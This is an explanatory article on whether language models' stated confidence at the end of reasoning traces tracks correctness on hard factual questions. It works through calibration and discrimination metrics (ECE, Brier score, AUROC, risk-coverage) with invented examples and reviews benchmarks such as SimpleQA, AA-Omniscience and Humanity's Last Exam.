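# Stated confidence at the end of AI reasoning traces and whether it tracks correctness on hard factual questions

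## What a confidence marker is and why factual questions test it

A confidence marker is a language model's explicit statement of how likely its answer is to be right. It appears at the end of the model's reasoning or directly after the answer. People want these markers because language models write false answers as fluently as true ones, and someone who cannot check an answer has little else to judge it by.

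In an invented example, a user asks in which year a minor nineteenth-century botanist died. The model first writes a few paragraphs of working, called the reasoning trace: the botanist was collecting plants in the 1850s, a last book may have appeared in 1869, 1871 seems familiar, 1874 is possible. It then gives its answer, 1871, followed by a confidence marker, "Confidence: 80%". Over many questions, these markers can be informative in two ways. Answers marked 80% may be right about 80% of the time, which researchers call calibration. Right answers may also tend to have higher numbers than wrong ones, which is called discrimination. A model can have either property without the other, and on hard factual questions it may have neither.

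### Forms and origins

The simplest marker is a number, usually a percentage. Others are phrases from a fixed scale. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, gave models ten bands running from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0) and had them end with the name of one band. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a similar ten-label scale, scores each label as the midpoint of its band, and also collects whole numbers from 0 to 100 from some models. Either kind of marker can be placed between a pair of tags so that a program can find it without reading the surrounding prose. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025), for instance, has the model write a score from 0 to 100 between two confidence tags after completing its answer.

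The form in which a model states its confidence affects how well that confidence matches its accuracy. Yoon and colleagues gave trivia questions to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, which is trained to write a long trace before answering. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.04 when the prompt listed confidence phrases with a probability range beside each, 0.06 when it listed the phrases alone, and 0.18 when the model could write any number. Yet the freely chosen numbers ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better than the phrases with ranges did. A poor result with one form therefore doesn't show that the same model would do poorly with another.

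A marker's position also matters, because a model generates text from left to right and a marker can depend only on the text before it. *CALIBER* (2026) expresses this as conditional probability. A marker before the trace can at best estimate P(correct | question), the chance that the model will solve a problem of this kind, while one after the answer can estimate P(correct | question, trace, answer), the chance that this particular answer is right. In the botanist example, the later marker can reflect that 1874 was also a candidate.

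Most confidence markers in the research literature appear because researchers prompted the model to give them. Some come from training with a reward that depends on the stated confidence. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained models in this way to end with a confidence score. They also trained models to write an "uncertain" tag in the middle of the reasoning, where a step looked unreliable. The tag can trigger a search for evidence while the answer is still open, whereas the score rates a finished answer.

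Confidence markers seem to be uncommon when models are neither asked nor rewarded for them. Yoon and colleagues' prompt told models to assess their confidence step by step, but three of the reasoning models rarely did so inside the trace, so the researchers had to insert a sentence that began the assessment. In 100 traces from before that insertion, they found only four with explicit reasoning about the model's own confidence. One of their traces, on which country awards the Order of the Elephant, settles on Denmark and ends with "I'm fairly confident, but I'm not 100% sure". They classified this as hedging language, though a reader would reasonably take it as a confidence marker without a number.

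Ordinary replies show a similar pattern. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing, without asking how confident they were. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge. Hedges still carried a little information, since hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. But the researchers had turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting, so the study did not test long reasoning traces.

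### Hedges, token probabilities and repeated answers

Reasoning traces are full of words like "maybe" and "wait", which usually apply to a single step or to a candidate answer the model is briefly considering. A trace can contain a dozen of them and still end in a firm conclusion. They may also not affect the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces off after each sentence and forced the model to answer immediately, to find when its final answer had settled. One model typically settled after 13 to 23% of its trace and another after 43 to 68%, and both kept hedging and rechecking afterwards with little effect on the answer. The questions came from mathematics, logic and science, and the researchers discarded every trace where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, which would remove many simple recall questions.

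The term "confidence" is also often used for two quantities that researchers measure and the model does not write. Answer-token probability is the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer as it generated them, which researchers read from the model's internal output. Output consistency is the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer. A confidence marker may disagree with either measurement.

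Measures of a model's confidence do not always agree with one another. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) scored the steps of the same reasoning traces in several ways, each from 0 to 1. On a set of very hard expert questions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B was right 11% of the time. The wording of its steps averaged 0.55 for decisiveness. Confidence estimates averaged 0.61 when based on token probabilities, 0.70 when based on consistency under resampling, and 0.82 when they also used the model's hidden states (its internal activations). The scales are only loosely comparable, since the token-based figure depends on a rescaling the researchers chose. The questions also tested mathematics, science and law rather than recall. Still, anyone who reports a model's "confidence" has to specify which of these quantities they mean.

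### How training leads to a marker

A language model gets most of its factual knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It tends to learn facts that recur often in the text, but may form only a vague association for a date that appeared twice. The text also contains many examples of people saying how sure they are, so the model learns those phrases along with the facts.

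The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. If the examples are helpful replies to requests, the result is an instruct model, which developers usually refine with reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewarding the replies people prefer. To build a reasoning model, developers add long traces to the examples, often traces that a stronger model wrote. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B learned from 800,000 such responses, of which 600,000 contained long reasoning. A sentence like "I'm pretty sure" fitted what the stronger model knew, but the smaller model may copy it without having the same knowledge.

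Many reasoning models then go through outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question, a checker compares its final answer with the known one, and the model gets a reward only if they match. *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, from MIT's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, traces overconfidence to this rule. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-supported answer, and a wrong answer gets none whether it is marked "Confidence: 20%" or "Confidence: 100%". The reward doesn't depend on the confidence line, so any accuracy in that line must come from something else. The MIT researchers developed a method, RLCR, that adds a reward for calibration.

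### History: stated confidence from 2022 to 2024

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, produced the first calibrated confidence in words by fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow each arithmetic answer with a percentage or a word such as "medium". They distrusted token probabilities because a nearly certain claim can have many paraphrases, each improbable as a string of words. They labelled each training answer with GPT-3's success rate on that type of problem. This was a rough measure, since even 10 × 10 = 100 could get a low confidence label if GPT-3 did badly on problems of that type. On new questions with several right answers, the stated confidence had a mean squared error of 22.0%, against 37.4% for token probabilities. On multiplication and division, token probabilities did better, with 10.4% against 15.5%. In the same year, Kadavath, Conerly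 and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied self-knowledge without relying on confidence stated in words. Their P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when shown its own answer and asked whether it is correct. Their P(IK), for "I know", comes from an extra output layer trained to predict, from the question alone, whether the model will answer correctly. They also tried having the model state P(IK) as a percentage, but stopped after seeing no major gain in early experiments.

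Later studies asked models to state their confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested chat models on factual questions and compared each stated number with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. Human-feedback training was known to distort a model's token probabilities, and the stated numbers were often better calibrated than the sampled shares. On trivia, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for sampling. On questions built around popular misconceptions, the stated numbers were still far off, with an error of 0.350. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reported less favorable results, mostly on reasoning tasks. Stated values bunched between 80 and 100%, typically in multiples of five, much as they do when people state their confidence. Even GPT-4 gave a right answer higher confidence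 than a wrong one only 62.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because the first asked whether stated confidence is better calibrated than sampling, while the second stressed how poorly it picks out errors. None of the models in these four studies had the training in long reasoning that later became common.

### Recalling a fact and deriving an answer

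A model that has never seen the problem 952 − 55 can still solve it by subtracting 52 and then 3, and it can check the answer by adding 55 back. But if the model can't recall the botanist's year of death from pretraining, further reasoning will only produce other plausible years, and no check within the trace can show which is correct.

Training has different effects on mathematical and factual questions. Zeng and colleagues used AIME, a demanding school mathematics competition, and SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, to compare models of the same size at successive stages of training.

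| Training stage | AIME, 14B models | SimpleQA, 14B models | AIME, 32B models | SimpleQA, 32B models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 11.3% | 6.04% | 9.67% | 5.32% |
| Imitation of reasoning traces | 46.7% | 5.69% | 65.7% | 7.28% |
| Outcome-based reinforcement learning added | 57.7% | 5.28% | 51.3% | 6.80% |

Learning to reason multiplied the mathematics scores by four or more but left factual accuracy roughly unchanged. The contrast is smaller in the larger DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-R1 answered 29.7% of SimpleQA correctly, against 21.4% for the instruct model DeepSeek-V3, and scored 68.0% on AIME, against 23.0%. A trace may therefore sometimes help a large model retrieve a fact it has partly learned, though the two models differ in more than their reasoning. Yoon and colleagues found that the trace had a modest benefit within a single model. When they removed R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's trace,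 accuracy fell from 72.7% to 69.7% on trivia and from 49.1% to 45.7% on a harder set of factual questions.

Inference can sometimes help a model answer a recall question. When asked which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500, the same model ruled out Solon because it associated him with a council of 400, ruled out Pericles as too late, and correctly settled on Cleisthenes. This is a real argument by elimination, but each premise is a recalled fact, and a model that misremembers Solon's council will rule out the wrong man just as confidently.

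In mathematics, a confidence marker can draw on evidence from the working, such as a check that succeeds or two methods that give different results. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence before and after answering and finds the largest improvements on mathematical tasks, which would be expected if the working adds information that the question alone lacks. Repeated sampling also helps more in mathematics. When Xiong and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5's stated confidence with agreement among five answers, the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one rose from 55% to 93% on school arithmetic but only from 52% to 66% on professional law. This is probably because calculation errors vary between attempts, so wrong answers disagree with one another, whereas a model with a false belief about the law can repeat it in all five answers.

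On a question about a forgotten date, a good marker has to reflect whether the model knows the fact, meaning that training stored it well enough for the model to produce it reliably. But a model could get much the same scores by learning that questions about minor botanists are hard and questions about capital cities are easy, and lowering its stated confidence on the hard ones, with no access to what it has itself retained. Kadavath and colleagues raised this worry about their own P(IK) and tested it with two models of similar ability but different pretraining data. Each model predicted its own successes only slightly better than the other's, which suggests that part of what looks like self-knowledge is a general sense of which questions are difficult.

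## How to score a marker against the truth

Suppose a model answers 100 questions as obscure as the one about the botanist and gets 30 of them right. It uses only three confidence markers:

| Confidence marker | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 18 | 22 | 45% |
| 75% | 40 | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 35% | 20 | 2 | 18 | 10% |

These invented markers are much too high, since even the answers marked 95% are wrong more often than right. They are still somewhat informative, because accuracy falls from 45% to 25% to 10% as the marker falls. Whether this model's confidence "tracks correctness" depends on which of these two facts the score measures.

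### Expected calibration error

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, N is the total number of answers, and accₖ and confₖ are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. Most studies use the version from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which divides the confidence range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width. With one bin for each marker, the example gives 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45.

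A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it, as all three do here. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each point stands for, so it needs the counts beside it.

Stated confidences tend to crowd at the top of the scale, so one or two bins can determine the whole ECE. For this reason Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, proposed the adaptive calibration error (ACE), which moves the boundaries until every bin holds the same number of answers. For one stated confidence per answer and M bins, the formula is

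ACE = (1 / M) × Σₖ |accₖ − confₖ|

In the example, ten bins of ten answers give an ACE of 0.45, the same as the ECE, unless one of the bins happens to be more accurate than its marker. If confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, the absolute value signs make no difference, and both scores equal mean confidence minus overall accuracy, here 0.75 − 0.30, wherever the bin boundaries fall. Reporting ACE alongside ECE therefore adds almost nothing when a model is overconfident throughout. This arithmetic probably explains why the two scores, which Zeng and colleagues computed with ten bins, differ by at most 0.001 for all eight models on SimpleQA but by up to about 0.02 on a reasoning benchmark.

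### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It takes the squared difference between stated confidence and outcome for each answer, and averages over all of them:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score is the mean of (cᵢ − yᵢ)² over all answers, where cᵢ is the confidence stated for answer i and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A perfect score is 0. A right answer marked 95% adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. In the example, the answers marked 95% add 19.9 in total, those marked 75% add 17.5, and those marked 35% add 3.05. Dividing the sum by the 100 answers gives a score of 0.4045.

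Squaring makes it best to state the true probability. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty for stating c is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when c equals p. The plain difference between confidence and outcome lacks this property. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% would then cost 0.42 on average and stating 0% only 0.30, so exaggeration would pay. Scores that favor the true probability are called proper scoring rules, and some researchers, among them Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, also use them as training rewards.

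### AUROC and ties

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one and asks which has the higher confidence:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ × P(c_right = c_wrong)

The example has 30 × 70 = 2,100 such pairs. The right answer has the higher marker in 1,044 of them and the lower marker in 324, and the other 732 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (1,044 + 366) / 2,100 = 0.671, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

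Ties matter far more for confidence markers than for token probabilities, which are rarely equal. In the example, ties make up more than a third of the pairs. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) gives them half credit, the usual convention. The formula printed in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) counts only the pairs in which the right answer has strictly higher confidence. Taken literally, it would give 0.497 for the example, which looks like guessing, and 0 for any model that always states the same number.

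AUROC depends only on the order of the markers. If the model had written 97%, 96% and 95% instead of 95%, 75% and 35%, the AUROC would still be 0.671, but the ECE would rise to 0.66. A program could sort answers by the new numbers as well as before, but they would mislead a person who read "95%" beside an answer with a 10% chance of being right.

### Why a constant marker can win

If the model gives the same 100 answers but marks every one 30%, its mean confidence equals its accuracy, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is 0.21, about half the original. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every pair is a tie. The constant marker does better than the original on two of the three scores, although it doesn't help the reader decide which answers to believe.

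A third set of markers uses the same three groups of answers but changes 95% to 45%, 75% to 25%, and 35% to 10%. Each marker now matches its group's accuracy, which the original markers did not.

| Markers on the same 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 95%, 75%, 35% | 0.45 | 0.4045 | 0.671 |
| Constant: 30% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Relabelled: 45%, 25%, 10% | 0 | 0.192 | 0.671 |

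Replacing every confidence with overall accuracy produces a perfect ECE but discards everything specific to the question, a well-known weakness of the metric. *JUCAL* (2026) calls this trick "absurd". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense present the Brier score as the safer choice because it is a proper scoring rule. This is true to an extent, and the relabelled markers do beat the constant one. But a proper scoring rule only guarantees that a model does best by stating the true probability. Informative, overconfident markers can still score worse than uninformative, modest ones, and in the example they score much worse.

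The reason becomes visible when the Brier score is split into three parts, a method that *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) introduced in meteorology:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (confₖ − accₖ)². This is the penalty for stating the wrong numbers, and despite the name, lower is better. In the example it is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.0625 = 0.2125.
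- Resolution = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (accₖ − acc)², where acc is overall accuracy. This is the credit for sorting answers into groups that differ in accuracy: 0.4 × 0.0225 + 0.4 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.018.
- Uncertainty = acc × (1 − acc) = 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. It depends only on how many answers are right.

The total is 0.2125 − 0.018 + 0.21 = 0.4045, as before. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* offers a more intuitive reading of reliability and resolution as differences between two Brier scores. Reliability is the original score minus the relabelled one, 0.4045 − 0.192. Resolution is the constant marker's score minus the relabelled one, 0.21 − 0.192. So separating the answers improves the original markers' score by 0.018, while overstating the confidence worsens it by almost twelve times as much. The improvement is small, since perfect separation would have improved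 the score by the full 0.21.

Confidence can track correctness in two senses, calibration and discrimination. Reliability and ECE measure calibration. AUROC measures discrimination, and resolution is a closely related measure. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and when a model is very overconfident, the calibration part far outweighs the other.

ECE and AUROC also diverge in real experiments. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained a model on mathematics questions with a reward for calibration, and its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) compares two training methods that reached similarly low ECE, but with few labelled examples one of them had a clearly worse AUROC. That method's confidence scores had apparently settled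 near the average accuracy, much like the constant marker.

Zhu and Ebert, writing about forecast verification, point out that statistical correction can always fix calibration afterwards but can't improve resolution. In *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025), a fitted correction curve cut the ECE of the confidence scores from 0.325 to 0.164, but a measure of how well the scores filtered out errors barely changed, from 0.079 to 0.076.

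Calibration still matters, because someone reading a single reply has no set of labelled answers to show that answers marked "95%" are right only 45% of the time. A correction fitted on very hard questions will also be wrong on easier ones, where answers marked 95% might be right nine times in ten. The relabelled markers' Brier score of 0.192 is too optimistic, because the new labels come from the same 100 answers used to score them. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* identifies this as a general fault of decomposing the score using the sample itself, which overstates what recalibration could achieve. Researchers should fit the correction on one set of questions and score it on another.

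### What low accuracy does to the scores

Imagine a model that marks every answer 95%, whatever the question. Its scores depend entirely on how many answers it gets right:

| Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.858 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 0.65 | 0.633 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.273 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.048 | 0.5 |

The confidence is equally uninformative in every row, yet the ECE ranges from terrible to perfect. For a model that always sounds sure, ECE is roughly the error rate. Ranking such models by ECE therefore mostly ranks them by accuracy, and a more accurate model will seem better at judging its own answers. For the same reason, models look better on easy questions. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that when accuracy is high, uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE.

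Real models come close enough to this for the effect to matter. In Zeng and colleagues' study, the six smaller models answered only 5 to 7% of SimpleQA correctly and had ECEs between 0.62 and 0.72. When Yoon and colleagues moved R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from trivia to harder factual questions, its accuracy fell by about 24 percentage points and its ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.195, but its AUROC fell only from 0.782 to 0.749. Most of the apparent loss of self-knowledge arose because confidence fell less than accuracy. Wang and colleagues found something similar in mathematics with a model already trained with a calibration reward. Between an easier and a harder benchmark, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% and its mean confidence by only 9.7%.

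A high ECE on hard questions is still a fair result. A model that states 95% confidence in wrong answers misleads its users, and does so more often when it is wrong more often. But a study that uses ECE to compare how well two models judge their own answers needs models of similar accuracy, or should at least report each model's accuracy next to its ECE.

AUROC avoids this problem, but it depends on the mix of questions. If we add 100 impossible questions to the original example, and the model gets them all wrong and marks each one 5%, the AUROC rises from 0.671 to 0.865, although nothing has changed on the first 100. A benchmark that mixes famous facts with hopeless questions will make almost any model's confidence seem to track correctness well, because a model can separate those two kinds of question with little information about what it can recall.

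*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a review, also criticizes AUROC for mixing a model's ability at the task with how well it monitors its own performance. Some researchers correct for this with a method from psychology. They estimate meta-d′, which measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, on the same scale as d′, the measure of ability at the task. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) explains that the two are equal when monitoring is perfect, and that meta-d′ is zero when confidence is uninformative. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio. The review cites a study in which AUROC and the M-ratio ranked models in exactly opposite orders, so the choice between them can matter a great deal. But d′ suits tasks with a fixed set of choices, such as true or false, and is hard to define when a model has to produce a name or a date without options to choose from. For short factual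 answers, AUROC on a carefully chosen set of questions is still more practical.

### Few values, arbitrary bins and chance

Using only three values for 100 answers is realistic. *Metacognition in LLMs* reports that over 75% of the confidences models stated on a 0 to 100 scale fell on just three values. Wang and colleagues found that three base models stated confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their responses, and that wrong answers clustered at the same high values as right ones.

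A marker with few possible values can convey less. If the model in the example had used one marker for both of its lower groups, its AUROC would have dropped from 0.671 to 0.643, because pairs it had ranked would have become ties. Merging two groups always lowers AUROC when the higher group is more accurate.

Yoon and colleagues nevertheless describe cases where relying on two values was associated with a higher AUROC. On multiple-choice questions, non-reasoning models tended to state 95% if the answer they had worked out was among the options and 85% if they had to choose the nearest one. AUROC rose because a missing answer was a sign of error, not because the models used few values, and factual questions without options don't provide that sign.

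Binning can also hide miscalibration, because errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose the 60 to 80% bin holds ten answers marked 65%, of which nine are right, and ten marked 75%, of which five are right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though both markers are off by 25 points and the answers with the higher marker were right less often. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that, with unlimited data, binning can understate calibration error but never overstate it. For an image classifier, they found that the usual 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, when the true error was at least twice that.

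With limited data, the bias can run in the other direction. Chance alone makes each bin's measured accuracy differ a little from its true value, and because ECE takes absolute gaps, these differences add up instead of cancelling. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier a million times, with 15 bins and samples of 200, and the measured ECE was systematically well above zero. The bias was largest for the best-calibrated models. In the example, if the relabelled markers were exactly right and the model answered 100 new questions from the same three groups, its ECE would average about 0.06. A difference of a few hundredths between two well-calibrated models on a small benchmark may therefore be just noise.

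Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of answers, which had less bias in their tests. This suits classifiers whose confidences vary continuously, but it can work poorly for markers with many tied values. Ten equal bins would split the 40 answers relabelled 45% into four arbitrary groups of ten, whose accuracies would differ by chance. If tied answers are split at random, the perfectly calibrated relabelled markers get an average ACE of about 0.09, compared with an ECE of 0. When a model uses only a few confidence values, it makes more sense to give each value its own bin.

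Smooth ECE, a newer method, replaces bins with a smoothed curve and sets the amount of smoothing based on the data. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) notes that this removes the need to choose bins but keeps ECE's other main drawbacks. For example, a marker that always gives the average accuracy would still get a perfect score.

Researchers usually estimate how much a score could vary by chance with a bootstrap interval. They draw 100 questions from the original 100 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recompute the score. They repeat this perhaps 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the original markers, it runs from roughly 0.57 to 0.77 for AUROC and from 0.36 to 0.54 for ECE. The model is plainly overconfident, but a rival with an AUROC of 0.72 might not be any better. With 1,000 questions in the same proportions, the AUROC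 interval would shrink to about 0.64 to 0.70.

AUROC estimates are less precise on hard questions, because AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones and few answers are right. A model that gets 5% of 1,000 questions right has only 50 right answers to compare with its 950 wrong ones. If a study samples several answers to each question, it should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole questions, since answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

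A paired bootstrap is more sensitive for comparing two sources of confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) scores stated confidence and token probabilities on the same answers and computes the interval for the difference between them, so chance variation in the sample affects both alike. Bootstrapping does not remove the upward bias of ECE, because each resample has it too. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives intervals that account for this bias when ECE is computed with squared gaps between confidence and accuracy.

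### Deciding which answers to accept

Many people use confidence markers to keep the answers that are likely to be right and discard or check the rest. The risk-coverage curve shows how well a marker works for this purpose. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, starting with the most confident, and risk is the error rate among them. In the example, accepting only the answers marked 95% gives 40% coverage and 55% risk. Adding those marked 75% raises coverage to 80% and risk to 65%, and accepting every answer raises risk to 70%.

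The area under this curve, or AURC, is the average risk across all levels of coverage. It is about 0.60 for the original markers if tied answers enter in random order. The constant marker would get 0.70. A perfect ranking would still get 0.34, because 70 of the answers are wrong and full coverage has to include them. Like ECE, AURC depends heavily on accuracy, so it can be interpreted only by comparing it with the best and worst values possible for the same set of answers.

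The original and relabelled markers have the same curve because they rank the answers in the same order. But a user who has to choose a cut-off without knowing the curve will do much better with the relabelled ones. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses half a point, and declining to use an answer scores 0. Accepting an answer then raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above one in three. More generally, Tan and colleagues explain that a penalty of t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer makes t the break-even confidence.

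- With the original markers, every answer seems worth accepting, since even 35% is above one in three. The user gains 30 points and loses 35, for a total of −5.
- With the constant marker of 30%, no answer seems worth accepting, and the total is 0.
- With the relabelled markers, the user accepts only the answers marked 45%, gains 18 points and loses 11, and ends with 7.

The original markers contain the same information as the relabelled ones, but a user who takes the originals at face value would do better to ignore the model. No version of AUROC can reveal this, and ECE can't distinguish the constant marker from the relabelled ones. *The ACUTE Protocol* therefore proposes scoring confidence by the expected utility of the decisions it leads to, scaled against an oracle that knows which answers are right. In the example, the oracle would earn 30 points. The result depends on the assumed rewards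 and penalties, however. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the user should accept everything, and all three sets of markers are equally good. This kind of score is therefore most useful for studies of a specific application.

### The figures a study should report

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. They propose adding a calibration column to every benchmark table. This would be an improvement, but if the column reported expected calibration error (ECE), a model could get the best score by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

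A study should report at least four scores: accuracy, ECE, the Brier score and AUROC. *CALIBER* reports the last three together because confidence can be well calibrated on average and still fail to distinguish successes from failures, as the constant marker illustrates. Accuracy is necessary because the other scores are hard to interpret without it. It also gives the Brier score of the constant marker, acc × (1 − acc), which informative confidence ought to beat. The study should give a 95% interval for each score and state how many questions the model answered, how many the model declined, and how the study formed the bins and counted ties.

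If the markers take only a few values, a study should also report the number of answers and the number of right answers at each value. Readers can then check the published scores or calculate others. For the invented model, three rows of these counts were enough to compute every score.

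## Hard factual benchmarks and the choices that change the result

How often a model is right at each confidence level depends on which questions a team asks and how it asks the model to state its confidence. Two teams can therefore test the same model, count correctly and still disagree about whether its stated confidence tracks correctness. Much of the evidence on hard questions comes from four public question sets. Three test recall, and the fourth, Humanity's Last Exam, mixes recall with a great deal of reasoning.

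### The question sets

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). An annotator wrote each question to have a single indisputable answer that would not change over time, then looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. If all four were right, the annotator had to write a different question. A second annotator answered the question without seeing the first one's answer, and the team dropped it if the two disagreed. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

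Wei and colleagues also asked OpenAI models for a "best guess" followed by a confidence score from 0 to 100. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but stayed well below the stated figures. They then asked each question 100 times and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. For the reasoning model o1-preview, the two roughly matched. Its answer frequency was therefore better calibrated than its stated confidence, though measuring it took 100 times as many replies.

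SimpleQA is repetitive. It includes 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and about a third of its questions ask for a date. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut it to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates, questions that shared a source, questions whose source websites restrict AI crawlers, and questions on which sources conflicted. They also rebalanced the topics and corrected some reference answers. Removing near-duplicates matters for confidence studies because a model may treat all 119 municipalities alike, which makes them much weaker evidence than 119 unrelated questions. The remaining questions almost entirely test recall. The researchers classified only 3.7% of them as needing reasoning and 7.3% as needing several steps.

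AA-Omniscience covers professional knowledge in 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, used GPT-5 to write its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources. They don't ask for a confidence marker. Their prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, and their main score penalizes errors:

Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

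Declined and partially correct answers count as zero. Given the penalty for wrong answers, answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. But the prompt doesn't state the penalty, so a model has to guess how cautious to be. When the benchmark launched, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort got 39% of the questions right, the joint highest accuracy. It gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, so its index was about −10. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of 36.

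Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Some test specialist recall, such as how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, but about 41% are mathematics, and many of the others require derivations. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had each model write an explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100%. The eight models answered 2.7 to 13.4% of the questions correctly and had root-mean-square (RMS) calibration errors of 73 to 89%. RMS error squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin before averaging, so it gives large gaps more weight than expected calibration error (ECE) does. These figures show severe overconfidence on expert questions, but they don't separate failures of recall from failures of reasoning. HLE-Diamond, a later 1,000-question version, is half reasoning and half knowledge,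 so a study could report results for the knowledge half alone.

### Choosing questions by their wrong answers

Benchmark builders often make a set hard by keeping the questions that current models get wrong, which also makes those models look overconfident. Suppose a model states 70% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, so it is perfectly calibrated on that set. If a builder keeps only the 30 questions the model got wrong and asks them again, it will probably still state about 70% confidence but get most of them wrong.

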